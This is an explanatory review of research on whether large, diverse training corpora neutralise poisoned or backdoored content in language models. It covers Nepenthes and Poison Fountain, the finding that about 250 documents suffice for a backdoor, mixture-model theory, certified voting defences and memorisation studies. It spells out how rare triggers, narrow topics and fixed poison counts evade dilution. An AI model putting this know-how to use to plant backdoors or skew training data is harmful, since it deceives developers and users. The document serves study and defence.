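# Does a large, diverse training set neutralise content deliberately injected into a language model?

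## The dilution argument and what would test it

Data poisoning means planting text in a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable to it because their developers gather training text in bulk from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. People often argue that this volume also protects the models, because a handful of planted pages should have little effect among billions of ordinary ones.

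Planted pages can get into training corpora. Some website owners run Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers, which collect web pages automatically, in an endless maze of generated junk. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces pages from one such maze into FineWeb, a public training corpus built from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies the web. Common Crawl captured 53 of the maze's pages during 2025, 36 of them in two crawls. A scan of the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those two crawls found one maze page.

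One junk page in 443 million documents almost certainly changes nothing, but the reason is less obvious. The other documents may dilute it, in which case a developer can protect a model simply by adding more text. Or a single page may be too little to teach a model anything even in a small corpus, while a few hundred pages that all repeat the same lesson might succeed in a corpus of any size. Futurism wrote in January 2026 that Poison Fountain, a project that tries to feed sabotaged data to AI companies' crawlers, could do serious damage at a large enough scale. That could mean a large number of poisoned pages or a large share of the training set.

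### How a model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine which token it predicts next. Small models have a few hundred million parameters and large ones have many billions. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, software runs the corpus through the model in batches. For each batch, it measures how badly the model predicted each next token, averages the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Each update is called a gradient step. Pretraining takes many thousands of these steps, and most documents contribute to only one or a few.

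After pretraining, developers turn the model from a predictor of web text into an assistant. This stage, called post-training, includes fine-tuning the model on example conversations, training it on people's preferences between answers, and rewarding it for completing tasks (reinforcement learning). Poisoned data can enter at either stage, but fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pretraining sets. They often contain some thousands of examples, so a few hundred poisoned ones can make up several per cent of the set.

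*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that training corpora usually contain between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, which holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion every month. Developers usually keep the details of their data mix private (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026), so much of the evidence on poisoning comes from open corpora and from models that researchers trained themselves.

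Those researchers often choose the amount of text by a rule of thumb that about 20 training tokens per parameter yields the best model for a given amount of computing power. This is called the compute-optimal or "Chinchilla" ratio, after the DeepMind model that made it famous. A model with 13 billion parameters therefore gets 260 billion tokens. Many current models train on far more than that, but even under this rule a larger model gets a larger corpus, so a fixed amount of poison makes up a smaller fraction of it.

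Here, "poison" means the planted text and "clean data" means the rest of the training data. Some poison is meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. Researchers who know the trigger report an attack success rate, the percentage of prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour.

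### The premises

Dilution means adding clean data to a training set while the amount of poison stays the same, so the poison becomes a smaller fraction of the set.

1. Proportionality: a document's influence on the trained model is proportional to its share of the training data.
2. Fixed output: the amount of poison an attacker can place does not grow with the corpus.
3. Therefore the influence of the poison tends to zero as the corpus grows.

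According to the dilution argument, *k* tokens of poison in a corpus of *N* tokens have an influence of *c* × *k*/*N*, for some constant *c*. If *k* stays fixed while *N* grows, that influence approaches zero. This conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument can fail only if a premise is false.

The effect of poisoned text on the finished model, after many thousands of training steps, need not be proportional to its share of the data. Proportionality seems plausible because each gradient step averages over a batch, so one poisoned document among a thousand of equal length supplies a thousandth of the terms. But those terms can differ greatly in size, because text the model already predicts well produces almost no correction, while strange text can produce a large one.

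The conclusion could also hold under a weaker assumption than proportionality. If the injected content's influence fell only with the square root of its share of the training data, it would still tend to zero as that share shrank. But twenty times as much clean data would cut the influence to a little over a fifth of its former size, compared with a twentieth under proportionality. Real corpora are finite, so a developer has to consider how fast the influence falls as well as whether it tends to zero.

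The direct test of proportionality is to train models that differ only in how much clean data accompanies the same poison. For one simple backdoor, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found no sign that more clean data weakens the poison. In models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents sufficed, although the largest model learned from more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports cases in fine-tuning where adding clean examples strengthens the poison's effect, the opposite of what proportionality predicts.

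Adding clean data can also change model size and the number of gradient steps, which makes the effect of dilution harder to isolate. Under the compute-optimal rule, a bigger corpus goes to a bigger model, and bigger models can learn from fewer examples, so a constant effect might hide two opposite trends. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained their two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, without changing model size. More data also means more gradient steps unless the experimenter prevents it. *Homeopathic Learning* includes a control with fewer poisoned examples but the same total number of examples and steps, to check whether longer training alone explained the rise.

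The fixed-output premise is a claim about attackers and the web, so it has to be tested by counting pages, not by training models. The premise looks weak for attackers with money or automation. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood training data rather than to reach human readers. A cheaper method is to post automatically in the comment sections of other sites. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) detected comments on 3.4% of a sample of about 182,000 crawled pages. If that fraction holds, a crawl twice as large offers twice as many places to post.

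State media suggest how much text a well-funded publisher can get into training data, though much of their output is written for human readers and is not poison in the strict sense. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracts 118 million state-media articles from the FineWeb corpora. State-coordinated text makes up 1.64% of documents in the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, another open corpus, which is about 41 times the share of Chinese Wikipedia, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* When a publisher keeps publishing, *k* is not fixed, because the next crawl collects more of its text along with more of everyone else's.

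Anecdotes about fooled chatbots are harder to use as evidence than they look. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in a few online posts and two fake preprints. She told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that she had expected the posts to leave no trace because there were "too few mentions", which is the dilution argument. Chatbots from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI still described the condition as real.

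But Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* dates the first posts to March and the chatbots' answers to April. That is very little time for text to pass through a crawl, a training run and a product release. Some of these chatbots search the web while they answer, and a page fetched this way competes with a few other search results, not with a training corpus. The episode may therefore bear on neither premise.

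### Count and share

The poison count is the number of poisoned documents or examples in a training set. The poison share, which many papers call the poison rate, is poisoned text as a fraction of the whole set. An experiment tests dilution only if it keeps the count constant as the corpus grows, because keeping the share constant means adding more poison.

The gap between the two is large at realistic sizes. Take the 260-billion-token corpus of a 13-billion-parameter model. A poison share of 0.1% sounds small, and it comes to 260 million tokens. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens each, so an attacker would need about 155,000 of them. By contrast, 250 such documents contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the corpus. Spread evenly, that is one poisoned document for every billion tokens or so. The same arithmetic for other sizes:

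| Training corpus | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share held by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (compute-optimal for 600 million parameters) | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (compute-optimal for 13 billion parameters) | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 20 trillion tokens | about 11.9 million | 0.000002% |

Earlier work on pretraining stated attacks as a percentage of the training data, typically 0.1%. The middle column shows why large models then looked safer. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, the attacker's workload grows in proportion to the corpus, and for the largest corpora it becomes unrealistic for anyone but a state. Anthropic, which develops Claude and was a partner in the 2025 study, criticises percentages because they lead experimenters to use volumes of poison that would probably never exist in reality.

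However, the percentages were more a choice of unit than a finding about scale. Souly and colleagues point out that the main earlier pretraining experiments trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. A given percentage of poisoned documents therefore always meant the same number of them, so the results cannot show whether the attack depends on the percentage or the number.

Even "count" is ambiguous, since it could mean the number of documents, tokens or gradient steps that include poison. Anthropic remarks that an attacker with one guaranteed page could always make the page longer, which would add poisoned tokens without adding documents. Whether that would help the attacker depends on how the model learns the behaviour, which can't be determined from a document count alone.

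### Size and diversity

People who make the dilution argument tend to mention size and diversity together, but a corpus can gain either without the other. Size is the quantity of text, and diversity is the range of subjects, sources and styles in it. A developer can double a collection of news by adding more news, or make it more diverse by replacing half of it with chemistry papers and song lyrics without changing its length.

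Injected text can be a tiny share of a whole corpus but a large share of one language within it. The multilingual corpus mC4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and covers 101 identified languages, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its Javanese portion has only 600,000 tokens. If someone injected 250 Javanese documents of 1,680 tokens each, their 420,000 tokens would be negligible next to the English text but would make up about 41% of all the Javanese in the corpus. Adding another trillion tokens of English would not change that share, and a model's Javanese might well suffer.

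The same can happen with any narrow subject, so the poison's share of the documents on its own subject, the topic share, may matter more than its share of the whole corpus. Adding diverse data helps if the new sources happen to cover the poisoned subject. In a corpus of fixed length it can hurt, because each added subject leaves less room for the others, and a thinly covered subject takes less poison to dominate. Predicting the effect therefore requires knowing what the added text is about. *Homeopathic Learning* also found that the kind of added text mattered. In its experiments, clean examples of the same kind as the poison led the model to pick up the planted trait, and general instruction data did not.

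### Four outcomes

The word "influence" in the proportionality premise covers at least four different effects poison might have, and there is no reason to expect clean data to change them all in the same way.

The broadest effect is damage to overall quality. Researchers measure it by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes experiments that mix gibberish, or text that switches language, into the training stream at controlled rates and then compare the poisoned model's perplexity on clean text with that of an unpoisoned one. The idea that damage is proportional to the share of poisoned data is most plausible here, because perplexity is averaged over ordinary text, which is what the clean data teaches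 the model to predict.

Memorised text is a narrower case. A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce the passage, or if it assigns the passage a clearly higher probability than similar wordings that were not in its training data. An attacker might plant a false telephone number for a bank and hope that the model will later recite it. The attack depends on the model retaining that specific string through all the later gradient steps, so the order and repetition of the training text could matter as well as the total amount.

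Claims and preferences do not depend on exact wording. Examples are the invented eye disease and a slant towards one company over its rival. Graf and colleagues measure such a slant with pairs of sentences that are identical except that the two companies' names are swapped, and record how often the model assigns the higher probability to the version that favours the attacker's choice. Clean data can directly contradict this kind of poison, but only if it discusses the same subject, however much of it there is.

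The intuition behind dilution is weakest for backdoors, where a trigger sets off the injected behaviour. An attacker can choose a trigger that hardly ever occurs in normal writing. Another trillion tokens of clean text may then contain no example of the trigger followed by something harmless, which would directly teach the model to respond to it normally.

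## What theory predicts as clean data grows

Under the proportionality premise, collecting ten times as much clean data reduces the poison's influence to a tenth. For damage to the model's overall quality, a short calculation predicts a larger reduction, to a hundredth. However, real training only partly meets the calculation's assumptions, and measurements on actual language models give different results.

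### The mixture model

Suppose clean text comes from a probability distribution *P* and poison from a distribution *Q*. If a share ε of the training data is poison, each example comes from the mixture (1 − ε)*P* + ε*Q*, meaning it is poisoned with probability ε and clean otherwise.

Write θ for the model's parameters, and call the average prediction error the loss. If *A*(θ) is the loss on clean data and *B*(θ) the loss on poison, the loss on the mixture is

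(1 − ε)*A*(θ) + ε*B*(θ).

The effect of a small share follows in four steps, given here for a single parameter.

1. Trained on clean data alone, the model ends at θ₀, the lowest point of *A*. The slope of *A* there is zero.
2. Poison adds a slope. At θ₀ the mixture loss has slope ε*g*, where *g* is the slope of *B*, because the clean part contributes nothing.
3. The parameter moves until the clean loss pushes back equally hard. Near its lowest point *A* is shaped like a bowl with curvature *H*, so at a distance *d* from the bottom its slope is *Hd*. The two slopes cancel at *d* = −ε*g*/*H*, apart from corrections of order ε². The parameter has moved by an amount proportional to ε.
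4. At distance *d* the bowl is ½*Hd*² higher than at the bottom. Substituting for *d* gives ε²*g*²/(2*H*), so the loss on clean data rises in proportion to ε².

With billions of parameters, *g* becomes a list of slopes and *H* a table of curvatures, but the powers of ε stay the same.

For example, if each clean example pulls a parameter towards 0 and each poisoned example pulls it equally strongly towards 1, then with a poison share of 1% the parameter settles at 0.01. The clean loss rises by one ten-thousandth of what it would rise if the parameter moved to 1. With a share of 0.1%, it rises by one millionth of that amount. The damage is so small because the clean loss is lowest at 0 and nearly flat around it.

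*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, by Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, proves the general version. The proof assumes that both losses can be written as power series and that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction around θ₀. It also assumes that training reaches the lowest point of its loss, and that the test of clean quality is lowest at θ₀. Under these conditions the damage is a sum of whole-number powers of ε, starting with ε², so it cannot scale as ε^1.5.

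Real training often breaks the last two conditions. If training stops early, or if the test data differ a little from the training data, the model is not at a minimum of the test loss. The damage from a small change to the model is then proportional to ε. This matches the proportionality premise, which is therefore at least a reasonable first guess for this kind of harm.

### What pretraining runs show

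Halder, Dey and Pehlevan also measured the damage in five models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, trained on text from C4, a corpus of web pages. The smallest was trained on 8.7 billion tokens and the largest on 39.9 billion, roughly the compute-optimal amount or more. The poison consisted of short chat exchanges in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger and the reply was gibberish or switched into French. A script inserted these exchanges at random positions among the clean documents until they made up the chosen share of tokens.

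Each poisoned model had a clean twin with the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule. Δ is the relative increase in perplexity from the twin to the poisoned model, on clean text that neither had trained on. If the twin has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned model 20.4, Δ is 2%.

Halder and colleagues found that the damage Δ roughly followed a power law in the poison share ε, Δ ≈ *Cε^a*. The constant *C* sets the overall level of damage, and the exponent *a* determines how fast the damage shrinks as the share falls. The exponent was not a whole number and changed during training. It began near 1, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. By the end of planned training, both *a* and *C* were higher in the larger models. Cutting the poison share therefore helped large models more, although a high share could damage them more than small models.

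The exponent makes a great difference to what a developer gets for the extra data:

| Exponent *a* | Damage left after a tenfold cut in share | Clean data needed to cut damage tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | about 3.2 times as much |
| 1 | 10% | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | about 32% | 100 times as much |

If poisoned text raises perplexity by 2%, cutting its share of the training data tenfold reduces the excess to 0.02% with an exponent of 2, 0.2% with an exponent of 1, and about 0.63% with an exponent of 0.5. The damage approaches zero in all three cases as the share keeps falling. But with an exponent of 0.5, cutting the damage tenfold takes a hundred times as much text, and a developer might find it cheaper to look for the poison.

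These runs do not test dilution directly, because each model trained on a fixed number of tokens, so a higher share always meant more poison. Using the power law to predict the effect of extra clean data assumes that the share alone determines the damage, and the drift of *a* during training suggests that this is only approximately true. The shares were also larger than in backdoor studies.

The fractional exponent is also in some doubt, because over a limited range of shares the sum of a term in ε and a term in ε² can look like a single power between 1 and 2. A fitted exponent of 1.3, say, would be weak evidence against a smooth model. An exponent below 1, as in the smaller models late in training, is harder to explain this way.

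### How rare examples change the exponent

Halder and colleagues trace fractional exponents to heavy-tailed data, in which a few rare examples carry much of the signal. They derive this in a simplified model that they can solve exactly, a linear regression with many coordinates. Each coordinate stands for one thing to be learned, and each training example bears on only one coordinate. The sizes of clean examples follow a power law, in which the probability of a size above *t* is *t^(−q)*, so very large examples are fairly common when *q* is small.

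The learner in this model caps the influence of every example at a threshold τ. Raising the cap preserves more of the signal from rare, large clean examples but also gives each poisoned example more influence. The best cap therefore depends on the poison share, and this dependence removes the smoothness that had restricted the powers to whole numbers. The resulting exponent depends on how many clean examples each coordinate has.

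With plenty of examples, each coordinate settles near its average over the poisoned and clean data. The poison shifts that average by about ετ, and the signal lost to the cap τ shifts it by about τ^(−(q−1)). The damage is the square of the combined shift. It is smallest when τ is around ε^(−1/q), where the two shifts are about equal, and it then scales as ε^(2−2/q).

With only a handful of examples per coordinate, most coordinates receive no poison. A fraction proportional to ε receive a poisoned example that the few clean ones cannot outweigh, and the squared error on each of these is about τ². The poison adds ετ² to the squared error on average, and the cap adds about τ^(−q). Choosing τ to balance the two gives damage that scales as ε^(q/(q+2)).

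For *q* = 2 the exponents are 1 and 0.5, and in simulations the measured exponent moved from one to the other as the number of examples per coordinate fell. For *q* = 4 the exponents are 1.5 and about 0.67. The mathematical result depends on whether the data per coordinate become unlimited before the poison share goes to zero, or the share goes to zero while they stay limited.

A developer can add clean data in ways that resemble either case. If the same model trains on more text, the examples per coordinate increase as the injected share falls, and in the simplified model the damage shrinks with exponent 2 − 2/*q*. If the model grows in step with the corpus, as under the compute-optimal rule, the examples per coordinate stay constant and the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2). The second exponent is smaller for most values of *q*, so dilution works less well when the model also grows. A coordinate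 is not the same as a neural network parameter, so this is at most a hint about real training.

Developers also don't cap each example at a threshold tuned to the poison share. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time has a similar effect, because training settles the directions in which the loss curves steeply and leaves the flat ones half-learned. In a model of about 168 million parameters, they found signs of the wide spread of curvatures this explanation requires. They call the mechanism plausible but say that several of its assumptions still lack experimental support. They also expect the law to change at very small poison shares. It may well not hold at 0.00016%, the share that 250 documents make up in the corpus of a 13-billion-parameter model.

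### Voting over separate parts of the data

A second line of theory concerns the number of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate before a particular answer changes. Dilution has been proved to work in this setting, but only for an unusual way of training.

The method comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each training example to one of many separate parts. The developer trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every answer. Adding or removing one example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

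Suppose 100 models classify a photograph, with 70 voting "cat" and 30 voting "dog". A poisoned example can at worst turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which narrows the lead by two. After 19 such changes the count is 51 to 49, and "cat" still wins. No set of 19 insertions or deletions can therefore change the ensemble's answer for this photograph, whatever the examples contain and however much the attacker knows. This guarantee is called a certificate. In general, a lead of at least 2*k* + 1 votes protects an answer against *k* changes.

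The certificate requires each model to depend only on the examples in its own part. The hash function must assign each example to a part based only on that example, or an attacker could move other examples between parts. Training must also be deterministic, so that the same part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi sorted the examples and fixed the random seeds to ensure this. The proof holds even if the original data already contains poison, and it applies to any kind of model.

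More parts mean more voters, but each voter learns from less data. The results show how quickly this becomes a problem:

| Training set | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
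| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are easy enough that a model trained on 20 of them is still somewhat useful, and 3,000 such models together do well. Photographs are harder, and when the training set was split into 250 parts, each model saw about 200 of them and was usually wrong. The ensemble then tolerated fewer poisons than with 50 parts. At best, the ensemble tolerated nine changes, or 0.018% of the training set.

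More clean data helps here, consistent with the dilution argument. If each part stays the same size, a training set ten times as large supports ten times as many voting models of the same quality. The winner's typical lead grows tenfold, and so does the number of poisoned examples the ensemble tolerates. Any fixed number of them eventually becomes too small to change the result. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each example to train several models, assigned in a planned way.

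### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit on how many poisoned examples any defence can tolerate. Suppose the most efficient possible learner needs *n* clean examples to answer a given question accurately. They conjecture that, with a training set of *N* examples, no defence can tolerate more than *N*/*n* poisoned examples, up to a constant factor that does not depend on *N* or *n*. If *n* is 1,000 and the training set has a million examples, the limit is on the order of 1,000 poisoned examples.

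Part of the support comes from comparing two possible worlds in which the right answer differs but the data differ in only one example in a thousand. A learner needs about a thousand clean examples before it is likely to see any difference. An attacker can make data from one world pass for data from the other by altering only about one example in a thousand. A distinction that takes more clean data to learn can therefore be hidden by poisoning a smaller fraction of the data.

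Rare facts are an extreme case. Wang and colleagues consider a task in which the answers to different questions are unrelated, so the learner can only memorise them. If a training set covers 10,000 such questions equally, each gets one ten-thousandth of the examples, and an attacker who targets one question has to outweigh only those examples. Adding clean data therefore helps in proportion to how much of it concerns the targeted question.

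The conjecture is about classification, where the learner picks from a fixed list of answers. It assumes an attacker who knows the true distribution of the data and can remove examples as well as insert them, which someone who only publishes web pages cannot do. The conjecture is unproven in general, but Wang and colleagues prove the limit for the memorisation task, a task of matching groups of inputs to labels, and classes that form round clouds of points.

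If it is true, voting is already close to the best possible defence. Giving each model only the *n* examples it needs produces *N*/*n* voters, and the ensemble can tolerate a number of poisoned examples equal to a fixed fraction of *N*/*n*. Tolerating more therefore requires a learner that needs fewer examples. Wang and colleagues achieved this by training on altered copies of the images as well as the originals, which doubled the number of poisoned examples tolerated on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of German traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

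The limit applies to one question at a time, and corrupting every answer is harder. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) objects that the conjecture can overstate the danger from untargeted poison, because examples that corrupt one answer may not affect another.

Related theorems bear on the exponents in the table of tenfold cuts. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who may replace a given fraction of the training examples. When some rule available to the learner fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest achievable error is proportional to that fraction. It also grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the available rules are.

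Dilution is less effective when no available rule fits perfectly. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that the extra error in this case scales with the square root of the poisoned fraction, apart from slowly varying factors. Cutting that fraction tenfold therefore leaves about 32% of the extra error. The result requires the learner to make some choices at random, because an attacker can force a deterministic learner into almost certain error with little poison. Many sentences have several reasonable continuations, so the case without a perfect rule is probably the closer analogy for language models.

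### Why ordinary training does not inherit the guarantee

A normal language model is trained as a single model on the whole corpus, and each gradient step can change every parameter. Poisoned documents can therefore build on one another's effects in a way that voting prevents. If the corpus is split into 1,000 parts with a separate model for each, and 250 of its documents are poisoned, at least 750 of the models are trained without any poisoned documents, whereas a single model is trained on all 250.

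The Lethal Dose Conjecture limits how much poisoned data the best defence can tolerate. Ordinary training may tolerate far less, so the conjecture does not show that a single model is protected either.

Developers could in principle train models on separate parts of the corpus and have them vote, but each model would be far smaller. Protecting an answer against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Splitting a corpus of 260 billion tokens among 501 models leaves each with about 519 million. Under the compute-optimal rule, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters, whereas the whole corpus would support one of 13 billion.

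Voting is more realistic for fine-tuning, since the models can share the same pretraining. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapt it to text generated token by token. The original certificate assumes that everything before the current token stays the same, but changing one early token affects all the later ones. It also counts any change as a failure, even a harmless rewording. They therefore add a second certificate that bounds the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs to produce a specific harmful token or phrase.

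With this method, Ghitu and Wicker could certify an AI agent's calls to outside tools against changes to up to 0.5% of the fine-tuning data. In tests with actual backdoors, the attack success rate fell from 40–48% to below 6%. But the whole ensemble has to run for each answer, and they regard the resulting delay as an unsolved problem. The certificates also cover only the data used after pretraining.

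### Inputs that clean text never contains

For ordinary training, a theorem in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) supports the opposite prediction. It concerns a learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors on its training set. Manoj and Blum assume that clean data use only some of the features the learner can respond to, and that the trigger uses one of the others. They show that a backdoor then succeeds once there are enough poisoned examples. The number needed depends on how varied the available rules are and how reliable the attacker wants the backdoor to be, but not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share can be arbitrarily close to zero.

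For example, suppose a spam filter adds up a weight for each feature of an email, and one feature is a hidden mark that no ordinary email carries. The weight on that mark doesn't affect how the filter scores ordinary emails, so they provide no evidence about what it should be. The only evidence comes from a few emails that carry the mark, all mislabelled as harmless, and adding another million ordinary emails would not change the weight.

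In the mixture model, this is a direction in which the clean loss is flat. The curvature *H* is zero there, so the formula for the shift, −ε*g*/*H*, fails because the clean data does not counteract the poison. However small ε is, the poison alone determines where the mixture loss is lowest along it. The quadratic result excludes this case by assuming upward curvature in every direction. Language models are far more complicated than a spam filter of this kind, but if something similar happens in them, one would expect the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found.

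*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that certificates from voting can cover triggered inputs, provided that the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data. The ensemble can only preserve the answer that its clean members would have given. If clean data don't help models learn the right answer for an input, there may be no correct majority to preserve. Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the tolerable dose of poison is then zero, because no number *n* of clean examples is enough to learn that answer. A good average certificate on ordinary test images does not reveal such cases.

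Average quality on clean text also fails to reveal backdoors, because an input that never occurs in the test set doesn't affect the average. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses accuracy on clean inputs separately from the backdoor, using simple models based on weighted sums of features. It finds that a stronger trigger in the training data can sometimes help the defender.

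Halder and colleagues also used a trigger in their pretraining runs, pairing it with a useless reply in every poisoned exchange. They evaluated each model on both poisoned and clean text, but fitted their power law only to the clean results. A model could therefore answer every triggered prompt with gibberish and still have a Δ close to zero.

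## Memorised text: how a larger corpus makes models forget

The best experimental evidence for dilution comes from studies of memorisation. Several research teams have planted known passages in a training corpus, varied the amount of clean data around them, and found that a model memorises less of each passage when it trains on more clean data. But this effect depends on the number of training tokens per parameter, so much of it disappears if the model grows along with the corpus.

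### Limited storage and overwriting

A model can store a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit by training small models on sequences of random tokens. These sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Encoding a random sequence takes a known number of bits, but it takes fewer with a model that has memorised part of the sequence. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorised. As the dataset grew, total memorisation rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Beyond that point, adding data reduced the amount stored about each sequence.

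At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Spread evenly, that is 0.29 bits per token for a corpus of 100 billion tokens and 0.06 bits per token for one of 500 billion. On real web text without duplicates, Morris and colleagues found that models with enough training data completed passages from that data about as often as passages that weren't in it.

These averages describe a document that appears once. A text that recurs can take up far more than an even share of the model's storage, because storing it improves the model's predictions each time it appears.

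The other reason is overwriting. A gradient step on one document changes parameters that thousands of later steps will change again. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual sequences during the training of Pythia, a family of open models. They attribute the forgetting of duplicated sequences to opposing updates from other training data, which would explain why a model needs so many copies to retain such a sequence. Adding clean data also spaces the copies further apart, so the model has longer to forget between them. A hundred copies are on average a billion tokens apart in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, and five billion apart in a corpus of 500 billion.

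### The Hubble models

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Hubble*. For each combination of model size (1 or 8 billion parameters) and corpus size (100 or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text), they trained one standard model and one whose corpus also contained inserted texts. The inserted texts were of kinds that developers worry a model might recite, including book passages, biographies with personal details, chat logs, and test questions with their answers.

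Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed matching documents from the rest of the corpus to keep these counts accurate. The insertions totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. Both corpora contained the same insertions, so comparing two models of equal size, one trained on each corpus, shows the effect of adding clean data.

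Dilution worked on nearly all the tasks. As the number of copies increased, memorisation rose more slowly in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the same-sized model trained on 100 billion. The model trained on 100 billion tokens needed only 16 copies of an invented biography to supply a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy, at least when the prompt contained the rest of the biography.

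The larger corpus didn't erase everything, however. Wei and colleagues also checked whether a model's loss could separate inserted passages from similar passages that they had left out. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted passage has a lower loss than a randomly chosen omitted one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For passages from little-read books, the models trained on 500 billion tokens scored as follows:

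| Copies in the corpus | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.0 |

One copy left almost no trace in either model. With 64 copies, the larger model separated the passages almost perfectly, while the smaller one often failed. Each passage is 1,000 characters, or roughly 250 tokens, so 64 copies come to about 16,000 tokens, or about 0.000003% of the corpus. That is about a fiftieth of the share that 250 poisoned documents made up in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus. A model can therefore retain a text even when it makes up a tiny share of the training data.

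A lower loss is weaker evidence of memorisation than word-for-word reproduction, though. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss, but the model only began to reproduce the passage word for word at 16 copies.

### When the text appears

Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, confining the insertions to one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies fell in the first quarter, the finished model had not retained them. When they all fell in the last quarter, it retained more than a model trained on the same copies spread throughout training. Checkpoints from these runs show that memorisation rose during the insertions, peaked when they stopped, and then decayed, even for texts with 256 copies.

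Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found a similar decay with questions from seven standard benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare models. They inserted questions with their correct answers into the corpus 4, 12, 36 or 144 times and kept 10,000 others out for comparison. The difference in accuracy between the two groups measures how much the model gained from seeing the answers.

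In one experiment, a model with 124 million parameters was first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount for its size. The questions were inserted into the next 2.5 billion tokens, and all later data was clean. After 2.5 billion clean tokens, the model still did better on the inserted questions than on other questions, regardless of the number of copies. After about 12.5 billion clean tokens, the gap in accuracy had disappeared, even for questions the model had seen 144 times.

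Bordt and colleagues call these questions completely forgotten, but a later experiment suggests that a small effect can remain. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Most of the effect faded, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after training on five times the compute-optimal amount of clean data.

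The lasting effect of 144 copies is uncertain. Four copies also appeared to have a lasting effect, although the numbers of copies in between did not. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed systematically, and such a difference might also explain part of the result for 144 copies.

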